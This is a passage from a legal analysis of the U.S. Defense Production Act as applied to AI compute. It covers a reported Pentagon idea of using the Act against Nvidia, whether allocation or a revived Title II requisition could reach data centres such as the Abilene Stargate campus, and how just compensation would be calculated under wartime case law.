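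Title II would not have given Hegseth everything he wanted either. Requisition transfers property as it is, so the government might at most have obtained Anthropic's machines and a copy of the existing model. Retraining Claude would still have required engineers, and Title II, like the priority power, did not let the President force anyone to take a job.

### The Nvidia report

On November 25, 2026, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in a dispute over who should run the company. The discussion took place during talks the previous weekend. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12 in a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on November 23.

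The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026). Two of them said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had also taken part. An administration official told the newspaper that the Pentagon could use the Act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which might have reduced Nvidia's profits.

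A Pentagon official said that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Trump did say that he had persuaded the board to bring Huang back, but it was unclear whether the DPA idea ever reached him. A person familiar with the board's thinking told the Post that the board had not seen the talks as a threat. Even if the discussions took place, there is no good evidence that they affected the outcome.

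The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* pointed out that the DPA does not let a President change a private company's personnel. To get the decision they wanted about Nvidia's management, the officials weighing Huang's reinstatement would have had to threaten the company with priority orders, which the Act does allow. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told the Post that the law does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would work better.

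Greenwalt is probably right about the law. The President must consider a contract necessary or appropriate for national defense before giving it priority, and an order meant to punish a board would be hard to justify on that ground. But courts tend to defer to Presidents on defense needs, and the military uses Nvidia's chips. If officials had ordered chips that the Pentagon could plausibly use, Nvidia would have had trouble proving that the orders were meant as punishment.

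Under Title II, officials could have requisitioned or condemned some of Nvidia's property and decided who ran that property, much as Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer did in 1952 when he left the steel companies' presidents in charge of the seized mills. But Nvidia's board would still have chosen the company's chief executive.

### Can the government allocate a company's computing time?

Neither dispute tested allocation, the surviving power that comes closest to Title II. In 1950 Congress let the President allocate "materials and facilities", and it later added "services". Suppose a company owns a data center in Ohio with 100,000 AI chips, and the Defense Department needs 20,000 of them for three months.

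If the company rents computing time to customers, the department can place a priority order for time on 20,000 chips and doesn't need an allocation.

The case is harder if the company uses the entire cluster to train its own models. The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform, and this company does not rent out chips. The government would then have to argue that section 101 lets it allocate the data center itself, as a facility.

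The same rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for priority orders the government expects to place. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as diverting a facility to another purpose. An allotment limits how much of a material, service or facility can go to a particular use. On a broad reading of the Act, the government could direct the Ohio company to halt part of its training and set aside 20,000 chips, then order time on them. The company would still own the chips, and its staff would keep running them.

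#### The case for a broad reading

The wording of section 101 favors the government. The President can allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Act now defines facilities to include buildings and services relating to their use. Computing time in a data center fits that description fairly well.

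In 2003 Congress expanded the Act's definition of national defense to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, which it defined to include "cyber-based" systems. The Senate committee relied partly on the findings of a commission that had counted computing equipment and software as infrastructure. This shows that Congress had computers in mind, although protecting a network from attack is different from using someone else's computing cluster.

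The Trump administration has read the DPA broadly for energy. In March 2026 it ordered the restart of oil production in California, over the objections of state regulators who had kept a pipeline closed after a spill in 2015. Days earlier, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had issued an opinion supporting the government's power to require the company leasing the oilfield to operate it. If that opinion is correct, the government can sometimes control what a facility does without taking it from its operator.

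The same month, Trump gave the Department of Energy authority to use Title I directly for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Agencies generally follow the Office of Legal Counsel, so the office's opinion makes a similar order to a data center more likely. But courts do not have to follow it, and ordering an AI developer to stop training its model and run the Pentagon's programs would take it outside its usual business, unlike ordering an oil company to produce oil.

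Some policy researchers have assumed that the Act can cover AI computing. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists computing capacity among the resources AI development depends on and treats a law that can prioritize the use of those resources as a national security tool. It suggests that the government might do best to reserve allocation for emergencies.

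#### The case for a narrow reading

In ordinary usage, to allocate is to divide a supply among the people who want it. Officials did this with steel, copper and aluminum during the Korean War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did something similar in April 2020, when it restricted exports of certain masks and gloves to keep them for domestic use. Those measures applied to a whole class of goods, whereas an order making one company give up part of its own machine would look more like requisition.

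The Commerce Department's rules support the narrower view. The department's policy is to use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or when they would severely disrupt normal supply for a long time. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order aimed at a single AI developer would be hard to reconcile with this policy, though the department could amend its rules.

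Owners could also argue from the history of Title II, which let the President requisition the use of a facility only after making the three findings, and only with compensation. He would have had little reason to follow that procedure if the power to allocate facilities had already let him use a private factory as he liked. A President who obtained the use of a private cluster through allocation would be using interpretation to revive a power Congress had let lapse, without the conditions it had attached.

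This argument has limits. Congress gave the President both powers in the same Act, so it must have expected allocation of facilities to mean something even while Title II was in force. The lapse of Title II also does not narrow the allocation power, which Congress has kept renewing. An allocation that left a company in charge of its factory would not duplicate Title II, which let the government take possession of the factory, run it and even become its owner.

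The scarcity findings that Congress added to Title I in 1953 may do little to protect an individual owner of computing hardware. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using Title I generally, but the statute requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order for one company's cluster would probably not count as controlling general distribution, so the President might need fewer findings to single out one developer than to ration computing time across the industry.

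A court would probably look at how much control the company had lost. If the government reserved a fifth of the cluster for three months, paid for the time and left the company's engineers in charge, it could reasonably claim to be allocating a facility. If it reserved the whole cluster for eighteen months and put its own engineers in the building, the company could fairly call this a requisition. The company's case would be helped by recent Supreme Court decisions, including *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, that demanded clear language from Congress before letting an agency claim a power of great economic importance.

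If a court accepted this reading, the order would fall in the strongest of Jackson's three categories, where the President acts with Congress's authority. Otherwise, the President would need another source of authority. Even a valid allocation might require payment under the Fifth Amendment if it amounted to a taking.

No plausible reading of "allocate" would let the government own the chips, ship them to a military base or sell them after using them. To do any of these, it would need the company's agreement or a legal power to take property.

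### The end date in December 2026

As of December 6, 2026, the DPA's temporary provisions are in force until December 11. Congress extended them from September 30 in section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 on August 8, the House cleared it 370 to 48 on September 1, and it became law the next day. The provisions were therefore still in force when the Department of Energy announced its Title III plans for refineries in October.

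The temporary provisions include the priority and allocation powers, all of Title III and most of Title VII, including section 705. If Congress does nothing by December 11, they will lapse, as they did in the autumn of 2025. A few sections have no end date, among them section 707, which protects companies from damages claims for obeying orders under the Act.

Federal funding runs out on the same day, a deadline that was still ahead on December 6, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds expected another temporary funding law lasting until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested March 31. But the September law extended the DPA in a section separate from the funding provisions, so a new law that extended only the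 funding would let the Act's temporary powers lapse.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved in April, would extend these powers to September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also limit the President's use of the Title I priority power to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. An official who wanted to repeat Hegseth's threat would then have to connect it to one of these. That might not be difficult, since Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in effect at any time, some for decades. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

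## What a revived Title II would reach in a compute cluster

If Congress re-enacted section 201 word for word as it stood when it lapsed in 1953, with requisition in subsection (a) and condemnation in subsection (b), the rest of the DPA would supply today's definitions. How well the old wording fits AI hardware depends on details such as who owns the chips and who holds the lease, so it helps to apply it to a real site. The OpenAI Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because the companies behind it have published a lot about it.

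### The Abilene campus

The campus has eight buildings on 875 acres, according to TechSpot. Crusoe, which built it, designed each building to run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a single network (Crusoe, 2025), for a total of up to 400,000 chips.

The computing hardware at the Stargate campus in Abilene can draw about 824 megawatts, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026, updated November 1) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings. Together the chips have the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Cooling and lighting bring the campus total to about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The electricity comes from the grid and on-site gas turbines.

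These are estimates. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to its customer, and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the other two were running by November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which ranks Abilene third, reports that about 80 percent of the group's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

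Different companies own the campus's buildings and chips. The buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which raised $15 billion for them, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan. Oracle has a long-term lease on the entire campus, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Oracle also owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe operates at least the first two buildings, according to CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development*. The site is part of the Lancium Clean Campus, so the energy company Lancium may also have an interest in the land.

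### Equipment, real property and contracts

| Part of the campus | Who holds it | Category in section 201 | How the government could take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network switches | Oracle | Equipment or component parts | Requisition, or condemnation along with the site |
| Chillers, turbines, transformers | Probably the joint venture | Equipment, or real property if fixed in place | Condemnation; requisition is doubtful |
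| Buildings, substation, land | The joint venture, perhaps Lancium | Real property | Condemnation |
| Lease of the campus | Oracle | Interest in real property | Condemnation |
| Power and gas contracts | Whoever signed them | Not listed | No clear route |
| Reserved computing time | OpenAI | Not listed | Only indirectly, by taking the use of the chips |

The chips are the easiest part to classify, since section 201 covered any equipment and its component parts. Oracle couldn't object that OpenAI was using the machines, because section 201 lacked the 1941 law's exemption for machinery in use.

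It is less clear whether a revived Title II would reach the cooling and power equipment. After 1951 the President could not requisition real property, except to demolish it, and courts often treat machinery permanently attached to a building as real property. Oracle installed its server racks after Crusoe had put up the building and could presumably disconnect and remove them, so they are probably movable goods. A chiller that supplies a whole building through fixed pipes looks more like part of the building.

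Crusoe's design cools the chips by pumping liquid directly to them, and they can't run without the chillers. If officials requisitioned only the servers, the United States would own 50,000 chips in each of eight buildings, but the joint venture could refuse to cool them, power them or let anyone in.

For anything urgent, the chips would have to stay where they are, because moving them would be slow. Epoch AI assumed that Oracle needed about three months to install 50,000 chips in the first building. The government would also need a site with liquid cooling and about 103 megawatts of power for each building's worth of chips. The first building took about 16 months to go from land clearing to full operation.

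Condemnation avoids this problem. The current definition of "facilities", reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title VII*, covers buildings, structures and "other improvements to real property", which would include the substation and the gas plant. Subsection (b) also covered bare land, so the government could condemn the route for another power line. Collins (2026) reports in *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby* that eminent domain already forces some landowners to sell property for infrastructure that serves data centers.

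Subsection (b) covered personal property on a site, so one court case could include the buildings, the chillers and the chips. In Abilene, the chips may be worth more than the buildings. TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips, compared with $15 billion for the construction project. A President could therefore condemn a building mainly to get its chips, without making the findings Congress required for taking equipment.

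Instead of taking the whole campus, the government could condemn only Oracle's lease, which is an interest in the real property, and take the chips with it. This would disturb fewer people, since the joint venture would keep its buildings and collect rent from the United States, and Crusoe could go on running the site. On other sites the AI developer is the tenant. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

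A power contract is a supplier's promise to deliver electricity, whereas section 201 listed only physical property, its use, and interests in land. If the government took the campus, the utility might have no duty to keep supplying it on the old terms. Officials could sign a new contract or place a priority order for electricity.

Requisitioning a cluster's turbines as well as its servers could involve two departments. Under a 2012 executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, the Secretary of Energy holds the priority and allocation powers over energy, and the Secretary of Commerce holds them over most other goods, services and facilities. The order delegates only powers that exist now, so the President would have to delegate a revived requisition power separately. If he divided it the same way, the Commerce Department would requisition the servers and the Energy Department would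 requisition the turbines.

OpenAI's reserved computing time is also a contract right. The government could requisition the use of the machines from Oracle without taking that right, and Oracle would then have nothing left to supply to OpenAI. But the government could not replace OpenAI as Oracle's customer and demand the same service at the same price. It would have to negotiate with Oracle for that service or use a priority order.

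Section 201 was poorly suited to taking model weights or staff. Congress defined "materials" in 1950 to include technical information, but it rewrote the definitions in 1992. In any case, section 201 reached only materials needed to make, service or operate equipment. That would include the software that assigns work to the chips but not a trained model, because the chips run equally well without it. The government might get a copy of the model by requisitioning the drives that held it, but the copy would be useless if OpenAI had encrypted it and kept the key. Engineers would be free to resign on the day of the taking.

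### Could a President make the three findings?

Suppose the Defense Department wants to requisition the use of one building's computers for six months. The order would cover 50,000 chips with the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. Requesting one building is easier to defend than demanding the whole campus, and it is practical because each building has its own network.

The President would first have to find that the use of the equipment is needed for national defense. Military planning, intelligence analysis and defending networks against attack would qualify. Some civilian work would too, because the definition of national defense now covers critical infrastructure.

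A shutdown would be much harder to justify. Suppose officials want to stop a training run in Abilene because they believe it is about to produce a dangerous model. Section 201(a) required a finding that the *use* of the equipment was needed, but here the government wants nobody to use it. Its lawyers could propose running safety tests on the machines, but a court might see that as a pretext. Subsection (b) would suit the government better, because it did not require a finding that the use was needed.

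#### An "immediate and impending" need for computing

The clearest case for requisition would be an attack that destroyed the military's own data centers, because commanders would need replacements that week. Another strong case would be a cyberattack in progress that defenders could contain only by running AI models on a very large scale.

A plan to train a better model than a foreign rival by the following year would be a much weaker case for requisition, because the department could presumably have foreseen the need and arranged to buy computing time. Whether a need is immediate depends more on when the work must start than on how long it takes. In a war, the government might have to start a six-month training run now for the result to be any use. But if the department's own engineers would not be ready to use the chips until spring, the President could not properly take them in December.

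The need also had to be one that would not allow "resort to any other source of supply". Computing time is easier to replace than a specialized machine, because many companies rent it out and most jobs can run in more than one place. A job for 50,000 chips could run at dozens of sites, though one that needed the whole campus would have fewer alternatives. A timeline from Epoch AI puts four other American sites, owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft, above 700,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026, but some of its entries were forecasts.

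Oracle could therefore ask why the government had chosen Abilene. If another company had spare capacity and was willing to rent it, the requisition would fail this test. But if every large site was busy, Oracle could not defeat the finding just by pointing to another company's busy chips, because every other owner could do the same and the President could requisition none of them.

#### Would priority orders have to come first?

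To show that they had exhausted "all other means", officials would at least have to offer to rent the chips. If Oracle or OpenAI refused, officials would probably have to try a priority order as well.

A priority order for computing time would let the department use the same chips. The terms would almost certainly be fair, because section 707 of the 1950 Act barred sellers from charging more for priority orders than for comparable ones. The same section would protect Oracle from a damages claim by OpenAI. Oracle would struggle to argue that it does not offer the service, because it already rents these chips out.

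Officials could skip the priority order with more confidence in two situations. The first is when the work is so secret that the department must control the building and decide who enters, which it could not do by renting time on Oracle's machines. The second is when a company does not rent out its chips, because it could refuse a priority order for a service it does not sell. Meta, for example, both owns and uses its Prometheus site, according to Epoch AI. Officials might still have to consider allocation, but they could argue that its reach is too doubtful for it to be a real alternative.

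If Oracle refused a valid priority order, the government could prosecute it or ask a court to enforce the order. The 1950 text did not settle whether the government would have to finish that lawsuit before requisitioning the property. A clear refusal ought to be enough, because waiting for the lawsuit to end would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

### Taking title or taking only the use

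| Method | What the government must do first | What it could then do | Who would probably run the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition the chips outright | Make the three findings and issue an order | Keep, move or sell them | Oracle under contract, or a new operator elsewhere |
| Requisition the use of the chips | Make the three findings and issue an order | Run its own work for a limited time | Oracle under contract |
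| Condemn temporary use of a building and its contents | File a declaration of taking and deposit the estimated rent | Control the building, power and machines for a limited time | Crusoe and Oracle under contract, or replacements |
| Condemn the campus outright | File a declaration of taking and deposit the estimated full value | Keep it permanently and rebuild it | Anyone the government hired |

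Requisition is the fastest option on paper, because the President could make the findings and issue the order on the same day, without a judge or a deposit. In practice, it would be quick only if the companies cooperated, because the order would not get the government into a locked building. In Abilene, the building belongs to the joint venture rather than to Oracle.

Condemnation would need more preparation, although less than in 1952. The government then faced dozens of steel mills in many court districts. The Abilene campus lies in one district, so lawyers could describe it in a single declaration. The deposit would be a bigger obstacle because of the campus's size. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $31.2 billion, which is less than the 2025 figures for the chips and buildings combined. By either measure, few agencies would have the money available to condemn it outright. To take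 one building for six months, an agency would deposit only the estimated rent.

For computing, taking the use of the chips would usually be better than taking ownership, because a department can run its calculations on machines it doesn't own. Oracle would get its chips back at the end without buying them, and the government would not be left with aging hardware. Ownership makes sense if the government wants to move the chips to a military site, modify them for secret work or keep them for most of their useful life.

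Even if the government held the legal rights to a cluster, it would still depend on the people who run it. To use the cluster, it would need administrator passwords, encryption keys and records of how engineers had configured the network, and section 201 did not require an owner to hand over any of these.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The campus had experienced operators, and a new operator would probably do worse at first. The government's best course would be to leave Crusoe and Oracle in charge under contract. That would require their cooperation, and if they were willing to give it, the government might not have needed to take anything.

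### Lenders, customers, foreign sites and aging chips

Compensation for the chips would normally go to Oracle, unless a lender had a claim on them. For a building in Abilene, the joint venture, its lenders, Oracle as tenant and perhaps Lancium could each claim part of the payment. Condemnation is better suited to multiple claims because the court can divide the money later.

The delay could still hurt the joint venture, which could not count on early payment from the deposit if somebody disputed the title. It would still owe interest on its loans, while Oracle, having lost the buildings, might stop paying rent. A long enough dispute over ownership could push the venture into default.

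Some sites have several users. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 2 site and shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. If the government took the whole site because it needed SpaceXAI's share, it would also interrupt Anthropic's and Cursor's work. It could take only some of the machines if engineers could separate them without stopping the rest.

The storage drives in a data center are equipment, so the government could requisition them with the servers and would then hold whatever customers had stored on them. That might include private conversations, medical questions or a company's unpublished designs. Officials would not automatically gain the right to read this data, because the Fourth Amendment and the federal law on stored communications would still limit searches. But section 201 contained no instructions for returning or deleting data. The confidentiality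 rule in section 705 applied only to information that the government had demanded under that section, and it let the President publish that information if keeping it secret was contrary to the interest of national defense.

Officials could give customers a few days to copy their files and then wipe the drives before using them. That delay would be reasonable before a training run that starts next week, but not during a cyberattack. If the government wanted only to use the chips, it could leave the drives with Oracle and connect its own.

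Title II would give the government little power over data centers abroad. Epoch AI lists a planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates that will belong to the Emirati company G42 and serve OpenAI. An American court could not condemn land there, and American statutes normally apply only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. It is less clear whether Title II would reach chips that an American company owned abroad, such as those at Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia. The President might claim title to them, but removing them would require Indonesia's cooperation or pressure on Oracle in the United States. A company that expected a requisition might also place its newest chips overseas.

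Finally, AI chips become outdated faster than the equipment Congress had in mind in 1950. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a site that was the largest when the government took it would have about a sixth of the leader's computing power 18 months later. The chips Oracle got back would still work, but OpenAI might no longer want to train its best models on them.

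If the government took title to Oracle's chips, Oracle might not get the chance to buy them back. Blackwell chips of the same model are much alike, so the exception for fungible goods might apply. That exception was harmless for steel bars, which the owner could replace from another supplier. It would be more harmful during a chip shortage, when the old chips might be the only ones Oracle could get.

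### Clauses a drafter would have to change

Some of these changes would widen the power and others would narrow it. They follow the order of the old section.

1. **Property the President can take.** The old list did not cover power contracts or reserved computing time. A drafter could borrow the phrase "property or interests therein" from the atomic energy law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Compensation for Private Property Acquired*. The clause should also include or exclude model weights by name, because otherwise the first dispute would be over whether a copy of a model is a "material".

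2. **The finding that the use is needed.** If Congress wants the President to be able to stop a training run, it should authorize taking equipment to prevent its use. If it does not, it should rule this out in both subsections, since condemnation would otherwise allow it.

3. **The finding of immediate need.** The President should have to state what work the government will do, how much computing it needs and when it will start. Without this, officials could describe almost any competition with a rival country as immediate, or take a whole campus for a job that needs one building.

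4. **The finding that other means have failed.** The text should state whether officials must try a priority order, and for how many days. The old wording would leave owners and the government to argue about this in court during an emergency.

5. **The ban on requisitioning real property.** A new version should let the government use the cooling, power supply and floor space that requisitioned computers depend on, and pay for them. It should also remove the ambiguity about what "to be demolished" applies to.

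6. **The owner's duties.** Owners should have to hand over passwords, keys and technical records along with the machines, because a cluster is useless to an operator who cannot log in.

7. **Payment.** For requisitions with several claimants, the government should pay the money into court, as it does in condemnation cases. Officials could then act without first working out how much belongs to each lender and tenant.

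8. **Personal property on a condemned site.** Congress should require the three findings before the government takes computers along with a building. Otherwise subsection (b) would let a President avoid the conditions in subsection (a) wherever the chips were.

9. **Customers' data.** The section needs a period for copying and deleting files, a ban on reading them without separate legal authority, and a penalty for officials who break it. Section 201 had none of these because a requisitioned lathe held nobody's correspondence.

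10. **Return of the property.** There should be a maximum period for temporary use and an exception to the fungibles rule for computer chips. The old text let the government hold property for as long as defense needed it, by which time the chips might be obsolete.

11. **Geographic reach.** Congress should state whether the power covers equipment that American companies own abroad. If it does, the duty would have to fall on the company in the United States, because officials could not enforce an order against a building in another country.

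## What the government would have to pay for a compute cluster

Section 201 required the President to value property as of the day of the taking and pay "just compensation", but did not explain how to calculate that compensation. The rules come from court decisions, many of them about property the government took during the two world wars. The owner generally receives what the property would have sold or rented for on the day of the taking, and usually nothing for profits the business would have made with it.

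### The market price on the day of the taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for chips it takes, just as it must pay for land. The US Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this duty covers personal property as well as real estate. The government had ordered California raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without payment, 47 percent in the 2002–2003 season, to keep the raisin market stable. When the Horne family turned away the government's trucks, the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, $483,843.53, plus a penalty. The Court canceled both the fine and the penalty.

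The government's lawyers had wanted a court to subtract from the growers' compensation the benefits they got from the program, such as stronger demand for raisins. The majority refused and used the market value. Three justices would have let a lower court consider subtracting them. So if the government took a cluster, it probably could not pay less on the grounds that federal policy had helped the owner get cheap power or kept out foreign competitors.

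In *Horne*, the Court also rejected the government's argument that growers gave up some raisins in exchange for permission to sell the rest. That ruling could matter if Congress wanted computing capacity for free. The Court had earlier let the government make pesticide companies disclose safety data as a condition of selling their products, but it said raisins were different because they were not dangerous. If Congress required AI developers to give up a tenth of their chips in return for a license, government lawyers would compare advanced AI to pesticides. But the pesticide data concerned the hazard itself, while chips taken for military planning would have nothing to do with the dangers of the company's models.

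The government would owe the market value of the cluster, regardless of what the owner originally paid. In the US Supreme Court's *L. Vogelstein & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923), a dealer had bought copper at high prices under long-term contracts before the government took it for the war. The Court awarded only the market value. Oracle reportedly budgeted $40 billion for the chips in Abilene's eight buildings, or $5 billion per building. Oracle would get $3 billion for one building's computers if that is what they would now sell for, and could claim $6 billion if a shortage had pushed their price up that far.

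An owner can also claim the best price legally available. In *United States v. New River Collieries Company* (1923), the US Supreme Court held that the government owed a coal company the export price, which was higher than the domestic price, because the company had the right to export its coal and could clearly have found a buyer. A chip owner might likewise point to higher prices overseas, but only in countries where US export controls would have let it sell.

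The market price of a whole cluster could be hard to determine, because 50,000 networked chips in one building are rarely sold together, though single chips and servers are sold often. When there is no usable market price, courts turn to other evidence, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*. An owner might multiply the price of one server by the number of servers and add the cost of installation. The government could answer that nobody could sell so many servers at once without lowering the price.

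Congress could not guarantee a low price by writing a formula into the statute, such as the chips' value in the company's accounts, because the Court held in *New River Collieries* that judges decide what compensation is just.

### Prices during a shortage

A government that suddenly needs computing power may push up the price of the chips it wants to take. The leading case on this problem involved an old tugboat.

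*United States v. Cors* (1949), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a 47-year-old tug that its owner had bought from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875 and repaired for $5,699.78. The government requisitioned the tug that October, used it to heat fuel oil for warships, and offered the owner $9,000. He took 75 percent of that, as the shipping law allowed, and sued for the balance of $20,000. The Court of Claims set the tug's market value at $15,500 but found that $5,000 of this was due to the war, partly because harbors were busier and partly because the government itself needed vessels.

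The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for any increase in the tug's value caused by its own demand for that kind of vessel, its earlier takings of similar vessels, or the reasonable probability that it would take more. The Court called this extra amount a "hold-up value". The owner could still be paid for an increase caused by a general rise in prices or by his own repairs. The lower court had not separated these causes, so the Supreme Court sent the case back. The US Court of Claims decided *Cors v. United States* in 1951, eight and a half years after the government took the tug.

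Unlike section 201, the shipping law expressly excluded price increases due to "the causes necessitating the taking". But the Court found that on the facts of *Cors* this clause and the Fifth Amendment required the same thing, so the decision would probably apply under a revived Title II too.

Suppose a chip's price rises from $40,000 to $60,000 in a year because AI companies are competing for supply. The government would owe $60,000, since its own demand did not cause the increase. If a rush of military chip orders caused $5,000 of the increase, the government would owe $55,000. Economists for each side would disagree about how much of the increase those orders caused, and the findings in *Cors* show how hard it is to separate a government's demand from everyone else's in wartime.

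The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950) involved an owner who had been waiting for prices to rise. The company held 17 million pounds of black pepper in 1944, when the legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound. The War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds. The company asked for 22 cents a pound, and the Court of Claims awarded 15, partly because the company could have kept the pepper until price controls ended.

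The Supreme Court reduced the award to 6.63 cents, although the lower court had found that this pepper had cost the company 12.7 cents. It rejected any extra payment for the right to hold the pepper until price controls ended, because nobody could have known when that would be or what pepper would then sell for. It also thought such a payment would reward owners who refused to sell to the government in wartime. An owner could still show that the legal maximum was unfair because of hardship specific to its own situation.

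Chips have no legal maximum price today. If Congress restored price controls along with requisition, the controlled price would normally limit the award. Without controls, the decision would still prevent an owner who was waiting for chip prices to double from collecting the doubled price. The award would reflect the expected increase only to the extent that buyers on the day of the taking shared that expectation and were already paying more.

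### Temporary use of a working business

The payment is harder to work out for an order to use a cluster for six months than for an order to buy it. The owner gets the machines back, but may have lost customers and will have older hardware.

*United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) reached the US Supreme Court after the Army took over most of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors had rented for 20 years to store car parts. The Army took the space in June 1942 for a term of about a year. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the ordinary long-term rent for empty space. The company said it had spent more than $46,000 moving its stock and lost more than $31,000 in fittings, while it still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

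The Court ordered a new trial. It held that compensation should be the rent a long-term tenant would charge someone who needed the space for a short time, including an allowance for the tenant's cost of moving out. Moving costs were therefore evidence of that rent, but the company could not claim them as a separate item. The government had to pay separately for fittings it destroyed, but not for lost goodwill or harm to the business.

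This would help a cluster's owner. OpenAI may pay Oracle a low rate because it has committed to years of use, but a court would ask what Oracle would charge a customer who wanted the same chips for only six months. The court could also count the cost of stopping jobs, copying data and setting up the machines again.

The US Supreme Court changed the rule on goodwill four years later in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a family laundry in Omaha and run it from November 1942 to March 1946, keeping most of its 180 workers and one of the owners as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, which covered normal wear, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond that.

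The family also wanted to be paid for its customers. The Court held, five to four, that the family could be paid if it proved that a buyer would have paid something for the use of its customer lists and the customers' continued business. It would not have made sense for the laundry to open a second plant for only a few years, so by taking the building the Army had also taken the chance to serve those customers. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had no use for the customers and was paying for something it never received.

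A small cloud company with a single data center would be in a similar position to the laundry. If the government took its cluster for six months, its customers would sign with other providers, and the company could claim for the loss if its records showed what those customers were worth. Oracle would have a weaker claim, since it could move customers to its other data centers. A developer that used the chips to train its own models would have the most difficulty proving a claim. It might lose its lead over a rival, but it would have to show that a buyer would have paid for six months of that lead.

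Under these rules, an owner may get more for lost customers after a temporary taking than after a permanent one. When the government takes a building permanently, courts assume that the business can move and keep its customers, even when it can't. Douglas thought the difference made no sense. The majority answered that an owner who expects the property back has fewer choices than one who can take the money and start again.

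The government might instead take control of the cluster but leave the company to run it, as Truman did with the steel mills. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned a coal mine the government had seized in 1943 to prevent a strike. The mine lost $36,128.96 under government control. The Court of Claims held the government responsible for $2,241.26 of that loss, mainly the cost of higher pay for the miners. The US Supreme Court upheld an award of the smaller amount by five votes to four.

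Four of the five justices thought that a government that runs a business must normally bear the business's losses and may keep its profits. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have made the government pay only for losses it caused. Many AI companies spend more than they earn, so the difference could be large. If a developer was losing $100 million a month before a seizure and $110 million a month during it, the government would bear $110 million a month under the four justices' reasoning and $10 million under Reed's.

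### Customers, tenants and shutdown orders

A company that has reserved time on somebody else's chips may get no compensation if the government takes them. In the US Supreme Court case *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. Before any deliveries, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for 1918 and ordered it not to honor the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. The Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel but not the contract, which had become impossible to perform. It worried that the opposite rule would make the government pay for an enormous number of wartime contracts.

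If the government requisitioned the use of Oracle's chips, OpenAI would be in Omnia's position, and the government would owe compensation only to Oracle.

OpenAI might avoid this result in two ways. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government took over a half-built ship, along with the benefit of the buyer's payments and plans. The US Supreme Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's place and had to pay the buyer. OpenAI could make the same argument if officials took over its contract and used time it had already paid for. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned hydroelectric power at Niagara and let the power company supply it to other private firms. The Court held that the paper company, which had a lease, was also entitled to compensation. A customer that leases particular machines might therefore do better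 than one that buys computing hours.

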